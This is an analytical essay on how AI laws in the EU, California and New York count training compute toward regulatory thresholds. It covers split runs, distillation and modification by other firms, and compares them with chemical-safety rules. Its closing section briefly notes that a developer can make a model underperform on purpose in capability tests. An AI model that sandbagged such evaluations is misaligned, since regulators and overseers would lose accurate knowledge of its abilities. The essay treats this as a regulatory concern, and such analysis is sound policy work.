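Suppose a developer spends 8×10²⁴ FLOP on a base run, which is its main pre-training run. It spends another 1.5×10²⁴ on generating private synthetic data, and 1×10²⁴ on later training that improves the model's reasoning. The total is

8×10²⁴ + 1.5×10²⁴ + 1×10²⁴ = 1.05×10²⁵

This total is 5% above the EU threshold. No item reaches the threshold alone, and leaving out any item would bring the total below it.

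| Item left out | Remaining total | Do the guidelines include the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Base run | 2.5×10²⁴ | Yes |
| Synthetic data | 9×10²⁴ | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Later training | 9.5×10²⁴ | Yes, if the provider or someone acting for it does the training |

Here all three items count, so the provider must notify the Commission. If the provider had published the synthetic data, the total would be 9×10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, although the model would be the same.

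The Commission lets providers estimate the computation by any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider might estimate 8.5×10²⁴ in good faith before the run and end up at 1.05×10²⁵, which is within 30% of the estimate. It would then have to notify the Commission when it saw that the total would pass the threshold. An inspector would still find it hard to prove that a provider whose estimate was a few per cent below the threshold had miscounted.

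### Changes made by another firm

Many firms take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. The European Commission did not want all of them to become providers of a new model, so a firm becomes one only if it uses more than a third as much computation as went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, with most fine-tuning left outside the rules.

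A third of the example model's total training computation is 3.5×10²⁴ operations. A second firm that used 3×10²⁴ operations to modify the model would not normally become a provider. If it used 4×10²⁴, it would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk, and would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

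The test is relative because making the same change to a larger model takes more computation. Training on a given amount of new data takes about ten times as much computation if the model has ten times as many parameters.

If a firm doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the firm uses a fixed limit instead of a third of that amount. The fixed limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) if it is any other general-purpose model. The lower limit can be far stricter than one based on the actual figure. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 8×10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is about 2.7×10²⁴ for a firm that knows this, but 80 times lower for a firm that doesn't know and can't estimate it.

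The one-third test can also leave a model over the threshold without a responsible provider. Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, and an unrelated firm adds 2.2×10²⁴. The total is 1.02×10²⁵, which is over the threshold. But the second firm added less than a third of the original computation, so it would not normally become a provider, and the first company neither did the extra training nor ordered it. If the second firm added 3×10²⁴ instead, it would pass the one-third test. It would also have to count the original 8×10²⁴, because it started from those parameters. Its total would then be 1.1×10²⁵, and it would have a model with systemic risk.

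The deciding question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and the one-third figure is only a guide. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might so far be large enough to meet the test.

### Has the EU changed the threshold or the guidelines?

The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current. In May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed only the original publication. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. But it describes the 2025 criteria, and the second date is probably a slip for 18 July 2025.

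The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission has to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. He wrote that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers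 more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Chemical thresholds don't have this problem, because the toxicity of a given amount of a chemical doesn't change over time.

### California and New York

The first American rule of this kind was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which a later administration revoked. According to Epoch AI, developers under the order counted the computation used for pre-training and post-training (all later refinement of the model), but not for generating synthetic data.

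California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment brought New York's definition close to California's. Under the original wording, a model qualified if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. A separate clause covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to a summary on JD Supra. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped both the dollar threshold and the distillation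 clause.

The current definition counts the original training run along with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and learns from scores. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, notes that both states include further training of an earlier foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that others can build on. A developer that starts with a model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and adds 2×10²⁵ of its own would therefore have a frontier model at 1.1×10²⁶. The definition has no one-third test, so even a small addition can take a model over the threshold.

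The total in the earlier example, 1.05×10²⁵, is about a tenth of the American threshold. If every item were ten times larger, the base run and the later training would come to 9×10²⁵. Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data would bring the total to 1.05×10²⁶, just over the threshold, but the American definition does not mention synthetic data. A state could argue that the definition's list of later training is not exhaustive and that making the data was part of training the model. The developer could answer that generating text is a separate activity from training on it. The EU rule is clearer on this point because the recital to the AI Act names synthetic data.

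California and New York also set a revenue threshold. In New York, a developer of a frontier model counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California uses the same threshold. In New York, the most demanding duties, including publishing a safety protocol, apply only to large developers. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities that do academic research, but California does not.

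Suppose an AI company with revenue of $50 million trains a frontier model. It counts as a large developer if it belongs to a group with revenue of $2 billion, but not if it is independent, even if investors have given it several billion dollars, because investment is not revenue. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so the test mainly separates companies that can easily afford the duties from those that may not be able to.

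The state AI laws add up the computing operations used to train one model. They count affiliates' income but not affiliates' computation, whereas under the PSM standard OSHA adds up the chemicals held by affiliated employers.

### Equal amounts of computation, unequal gains

Epoch AI's essay with Google DeepMind, which develops models that these laws cover, argues that training totals are becoming a poorer guide to capability, partly because some kinds of training achieve more per operation than others. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1 model, which had extra training in reasoning. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for further pre-training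 would have changed the scores very little.

The comparison is rough because it is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the figures for computation are guesses. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 work for longer on each answer, which is not training. The essay's second case has firmer numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, using about a fifth as much computation as the base model's pre-training. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

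In the example above, the later training makes up less than a tenth of the total but might account for much of the model's skill at mathematics. The law counts each operation in the later training the same as one in the base run. A weighted sum like the Seveso formula would need to specify how many operations of pre-training equal one of reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, researchers do not understand the separate contributions well enough to set this ratio, and the contributions depend on each other, since reasoning training works best on a strong base model.

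A second problem is that the total leaves out some computation. Researchers trained DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, with 3% of the computation used to train its parent model, and it kept 97% of the parent's performance. A count of DistilBERT's own training would miss most of the computation behind it. Training reward models can also take a great deal of computation, which the EU exempts. Synthetic data made up about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

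Some gains in a model's capabilities involve no training. A developer can give a finished model a web browser or tools for writing and running code, and it will solve problems that it could not solve before. No method of adding up training compute would measure these gains.

Epoch AI argues that a computation threshold can still pick out models for closer examination, even if it ranks them badly, because the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that use the most computation. It suggests combining the threshold with tests of what models can do, or regulating the company or the use of AI instead of the model. In the EU, the Commission can already designate a model on evidence other than computation, but it has to notice the model first. The American definition has no such alternative to the operation count.

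### Proposals for better accounting

Casper and colleagues discuss which computation to count, but not how much weight to give each kind. They start from the risk that developers will shift work into activities the law exempts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, DeepSeek had relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, R1, and left the cost of training R1 out of that figure.

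Their main principle is that a developer should count all the computation it uses on a project, including computation for the parent model in distillation, for discarded versions and for calculations that were not strictly necessary. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for counting only end-to-end training and excluding repeated calculations and abandoned branches.

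They allow two exemptions. A developer could leave out open models and data obtained free from others, since it may not know what went into them and anyone else can use them. It could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law does not penalise safety work. The Commission's guidelines differ on several of these points.

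| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent in distillation | Need not count | Counts, unless the parent is an open model from someone else |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Counts |
| Synthetic data that the developer publishes | Need not count | May count if published recently, for example in the past six months |
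| Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts, because it changes the parameters | Need not count if it does not improve capabilities |

If the developer in the example published its synthetic data shortly before starting the base run, the European total would fall to 9×10²⁴, but under the stricter version of the proposal it would stay at 1.05×10²⁵.

Counting all of a project's computation can overstate how dangerous the resulting model is. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with 3×10²⁴ FLOP each, keeps the best and deletes the others. The project took 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, but the model it kept is probably only a little better than one that a rival trained once with 3×10²⁴. The project total measures the developer's effort, so it is five times larger for the first model even though the two might be equally dangerous. The Commission's approach would probably give both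 models about the same total, but it leaves a developer more room to argue that useful work was only an experiment. This approach is not entirely consistent, because the Commission does count discarded samples of synthetic data.

Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to file an itemised report that an auditor could check. The Commission requires a provider that notifies it to give a total to two significant figures and explain how it estimated that total. An itemised report would list the 8, the 1.5 and the 1 separately, along with anything the developer left out and why. Regulators would update the thresholds and methods regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

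Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for computation and cost, and the law would apply to a model that crossed either one. Data written by people costs a lot of money but takes no computation, while machine-made data is cheap but takes a lot of it, so a developer that avoided one threshold might cross the other. New York's original law had both thresholds, but it applied only to models that crossed both, which made it easier for developers to avoid.

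## How far does the chemical precedent apply to split training runs and distilled models?

An AI developer can stay below a computation threshold in two ways that resemble splitting a chemical stock. It can divide the training among several runs, cloud providers or firms. It can also distil a small model from a large one, in which case most of the computation behind the small model went into the large one.

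Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare splitting a training run to breaking up a large bank transfer to avoid a reporting rule. None of the works on AI thresholds named below discusses chemical law, so the analogy to chemical law rests only on this section's comparison of the two sets of rules.

### Dividing a training run

In the EU, California and New York, splitting training into several runs does not lower the total that counts in law, because a developer must add later training to the computation behind the model it started from. A developer that uses 6×10²⁴ FLOP in one data centre in spring and another 6×10²⁴ on the same model elsewhere in autumn has a model of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP and must notify the European Commission. A cold-storage company that moves half its ammonia to the far end of the yard has two processes in law and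 can tell an inspector so, whereas an AI developer that splits its training gains only if the regulator never finds out.

Dividing the work among unrelated firms can lower the total that counts under EU law. In the earlier example, a firm added 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP to a model of 8×10²⁴ FLOP and stayed below the one-third threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed a stricter test in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, written while President Biden's executive order was in force. The order did not say whether fine-tuning counted, and they wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. From published data on how a model's prediction error falls with training, they calculated that 14.4% more computation reduces the error by 2%, about the smallest change that stands out from random variation. They suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of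 the original computation, whether done all at once or in stages. For the model above, 15% is 1.2×10²⁴, so the second firm's work would count and the total would be 1.02×10²⁵.

The 15% line is based on average error in predicting text, which is a poor measure of any one skill. The paper itself cites a case in which 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training computation greatly improved performance on some tasks.

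A developer can also train several models separately and join them in a mixture of experts, a model that sends each input to a few specialised parts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not state the Commission's position, considers ten such models of 10²⁵ FLOP each and recommends counting only the largest, because joining models mostly pools skills they already have. Ten models of 9×10²⁴ FLOP each would then count as 9×10²⁴, although they took 9×10²⁵ together. A chemical law that worked this way would compare each tank with the threshold separately. Erben, Negele and colleagues admit that developers could hide computation this way, and would reconsider if any did. The Commission's own guidelines add up the earlier models' computation.

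### Can regulators find a divided run?

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect a divided training run. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, and that these companies record each customer's use, verify each customer's identity and share reports on large jobs. They also assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months. The companies would flag jobs that might be training and add up a customer's jobs when those jobs ran one after another or exchanged a lot of data. A customer could disguise a job by adding other activity, but could not remove the computation that training needs.

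The paper argues from these assumptions and does not test a working system. Cloud companies already collect much of the information but share little of it. According to the paper, detection would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no exchange of data.

Adding up by customer works only if the cloud companies know which customers belong together. Erben and colleagues suggest that identity checks could cover a customer's corporate structure and real owners, much as banks' anti-money-laundering checks do.

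They also describe ways to verify a developer's reported total. The regulator could ask for two estimates of the computation, one based on chips and the other on parameters and tokens. In 23 comparisons, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A gap of more than ten times would be evidence of a false report. The regulator could also compare both figures with the energy used or a cloud company's records, and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported computation. That last check might also identify distilled models, because distillation improves a student model's performance while requiring little computation by the student itself.

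These methods have serious limits. Without access to the hardware, the regulator depends on the developer's figures, and a careful developer can make false figures consistent with each other. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need help from other governments. The checks are also too imprecise to settle a case near the threshold. If a developer reported 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, the difference would be smaller than the normal gap between two honest estimates.

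Checking a chemical stock is easier than checking how much computation went into a model. The ammonia is usually still in the tank, but only records of the computation remain once the model is finished.

Developers might also spread training over hardware that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity. The article adds that a shift towards reinforcement learning could weaken this argument.

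### How much does a distilled model keep?

A distilled model raises a different problem, because its developer may report the computation honestly and still be far below the threshold. How serious this is depends on how much of the teacher's capability the student keeps.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten, but their evidence is thin. They infer the figure largely from distilled models that were up to about ten times smaller than the models they learned from, and a smaller model is not necessarily as good. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure the saving.

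More recent experiments show that the result depends heavily on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised its score from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. On MATH, a harder set, the worked solutions raised its score to between 12% and 16%, only slightly above the 11% it reached with questions and answers alone.

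The student's size also matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports how one distillation method changed four students' scores on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Student's parameters | Mathematics, change in points | Programming, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

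The larger students still had room to improve, since the 4-billion model scored only 48% in mathematics before distillation. All four are much smaller than a model near the EU threshold, which might have 100 billion parameters or more. The trend suggests that distillation adds less to larger students, but experiments on this scale cannot establish how much it would add near 10²⁵ FLOP.

A student's size can also cap what it recovers, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) found with a student half as large as its teacher. But a student can outscore its teacher, and in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every student larger than its teacher did. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a stronger teacher helps at first, but beyond some point it can make a student of fixed size worse.

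Distillation requires computation beyond the student's own training, because the teacher has to produce or score examples. The student also needs plenty of fresh examples. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) describes students that went over the same data about twelve times and became worse at answering questions. They improved when they had nine times as much independent data and the same training budget.

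This computation can still be small compared with what it took to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose GSM8K score rose from 45% to 68% after further training on synthetic data. That training took about 2% as much computation as the original training.

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that in September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, greatly shortening development times and lowering training costs. China denied the accusation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, found that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

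The evidence therefore suggests that a student can acquire particular skills with little compute, but it does not support a general tenfold saving, because the student usually falls short of a much larger teacher overall. This is only partly reassuring, since the skill it acquires may be a dangerous one, such as finding weaknesses in software.

### Proposed rules for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own total, or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, to match the estimated saving in compute. Casper and colleagues would instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, unless the teacher is an open model from another developer.

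Suppose training a student model takes 3×10²⁴ FLOP, including the computation used to run its teacher. The table shows whether each rule would cover the student in the EU if the teacher is above the threshold and if the teacher is below it.

| Rule | Teacher of 3×10²⁵ | Teacher of 8×10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the student's 3×10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cover students of teachers above 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
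| Lower the threshold for students to 10²⁴ | Covered | Covered |
| Add the teacher's training | Covered, at 3.3×10²⁵ | Covered, at 1.1×10²⁵ |

The lower threshold depends on the estimate that distillation cuts the training compute needed tenfold. If the true saving is 2.5 times, this student is about as capable as a model trained from scratch with 7.5×10²⁴ operations, which the law would not cover. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's avoids relying on that estimate. But if a company distils twenty models from one teacher, each model's total then includes all of the teacher's compute, even if the model learned very little from the teacher.

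Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it and sell only the student model. Whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators look for unreleased models. Rules that covered the students of unreleased teachers would remove the advantage, but only if regulators knew the teacher existed.

### Pipes, weights and outputs

When one training run passes its weights (the model's parameters) to the next, the two runs are linked much like tanks joined by a pipe. Chemical laws add up the contents of both tanks, and AI laws add up the computing power used in both runs. The case for adding is stronger with AI, because a model that starts from another's weights keeps the benefit of the earlier training after the link has gone, while a hose that workers attach for an hour a month endangers both tanks only during that hour.

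The EU's treatment of model outputs is less like the chemical rules. A developer that distils its own model counts the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the teacher. The EPA does not allow the chemical equivalent, which would be counting the ammonia in a hose but not in the tank connected to it.

The chemical precedent is more lenient if the teacher model belongs to another company. A supplier and its customer each count only their own tanks, even if a pipe connects them. Similarly, a developer that buys answers from a rival's model never holds that model and may not know how much computation went into it.

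Regulators applying a rule that counted every link would also struggle to decide where to stop, as OSHA did with the steam pipes at Wynnewood. Text written by AI models circulates on the web, and Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains such text or which model wrote it. If training on any of a teacher's outputs made a model its student, the rule could cover almost every new model. OSHA and the EPA let employers leave out connected equipment that could not cause or worsen a release. An AI law could similarly cover only students that developers deliberately trained on a particular teacher's outputs.

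The dispute at Wynnewood also involved the difference between counting a chemical and deciding which equipment the rule covers. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy is about coverage. Without adding anything up, it applies the law to a student model because the law already covers its teacher model, as OSHA did with the boiler.

### Sister companies and small amounts

The EU guidelines count later training by the provider or on its behalf, so a sister company that modifies a model might argue that it acted for itself. A common-control rule like OSHA's or the EPA's would end that argument.

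It would not help when the two firms are unrelated. Chemical law has the same gap, but the gap is easier to close for AI. Chemical laws do not count a neighbour's tank, partly because a company cannot inspect or maintain it. A firm that downloads a model and trains it further has the whole model and can test it, even if the firm knows little about the original training.

The proposal most similar to Seveso's 2% rule for small amounts comes from Erben and colleagues, who would let providers ignore minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total. The Commission's list of exemptions contains no such minimum.

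Seveso limits each omission to 2% of a threshold but doesn't limit the number of omissions, while the AI proposal limits all omissions together to 20% of the total. The AI proposal therefore protects better against many small omissions, but it allows a single large one. For example, a developer that uses 9×10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 2×10²⁴ for later reasoning training could leave out the later training, which is 18% of the total, and report 9×10²⁴ instead of 1.1×10²⁵.

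The reasoning training might also account for much of the model's ability. Seveso guards against a similar problem by requiring a small stock to be kept where it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. Erben and colleagues would let the regulator require a developer to count a particular technique if it seems risky, but the regulator would first have to know about the technique.

Seveso takes account of how a company uses a substance by setting lower thresholds for hot solvents. How a developer uses a finished model also matters, because the developer can get more out of it by letting it compute for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per question can replace about 100 times as much training. But none of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed imposes a duty based on this computation.

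### Where the comparison breaks down

The best reason for letting operators split their chemical stocks is that one accident is then less likely to release everything. This reason does not apply to a divided training run, because training in ten data centres instead of one produces the same model, with the same abilities and the same worst possible accident. The law's tolerance of separated tanks is therefore no reason to let developers split training runs.

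Distillation also differs from dividing a chemical stock because it adds a capable model without using up the original. A company that splits 18,000 lb of ammonia between two tanks still has 18,000 lb. After a developer trains a student model from a teacher, it has both, and it can copy either as often as it likes. If the student keeps most of a dangerous skill, distillation has increased the number of models that could cause harm, while the total counted for each new one is small.

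A distilled model is sometimes much weaker than its teacher and therefore less dangerous. This is a real reduction in hazard, like that from the packaged refrigeration units that cool a warehouse with a fifth of the ammonia. But a count of training operations cannot distinguish such a model from one that kept nearly all of its teacher's capability.

Chemical and compute thresholds also measure different things. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* explains that officials rejected thresholds based on conditions at each site because a chemical's intrinsic hazard remains even when a company uses it in an unusual way. Computation has no such hazard, and Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls its relationship with risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Chemical law is therefore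 a better guide to which amounts of computation to add together than to how dangerous the total is.

### The case against counting derived models

A rule that covers distilled and modified models will cover many more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted over a million models on the sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Six people built Orca, which Pistillo and Villalobos give as an example of a distilled model. They thought a threshold ten times lower would still be manageable, because fewer than 40 organisations had then trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. That count of organisations was nearly two years old by late 2026, and computation has become cheaper since.

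Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of California's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, argues that lawmakers have to raise a threshold as computation gets cheaper to keep start-ups exempt, even though developers also learn to do more with less computation, so small models soon match the large ones the threshold was meant to cover. The essay concludes that regulating models has serious drawbacks even with a perfect threshold. In the debate over the same bill, the investor Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the threshold exempted many models that could not cause critical harm.

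Erben and colleagues share some of the concern about breadth. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Experts disagree about what role training computation should play, as the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found among its 166 respondents.

The duties could instead attach to the company. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers suggested this, and California and New York already use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A large company would then have the same duties for a teacher model and all its students, and no one would need to trace which model taught which. Distance, the objection to company-wide totals for chemicals, matters less for AI because weights and outputs move freely within a company. But a small independent firm that distilled a powerful model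 would escape these duties.

The other alternative is to base the duties on what a model can do. This would treat a distilled model and one trained from scratch alike, and a harmless distilled model would have no extra duties. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose, and that failing a test does not prove a model lacks the skill. Testing also takes time and money, so a regulator would still need a way to choose which of a million models to test first.
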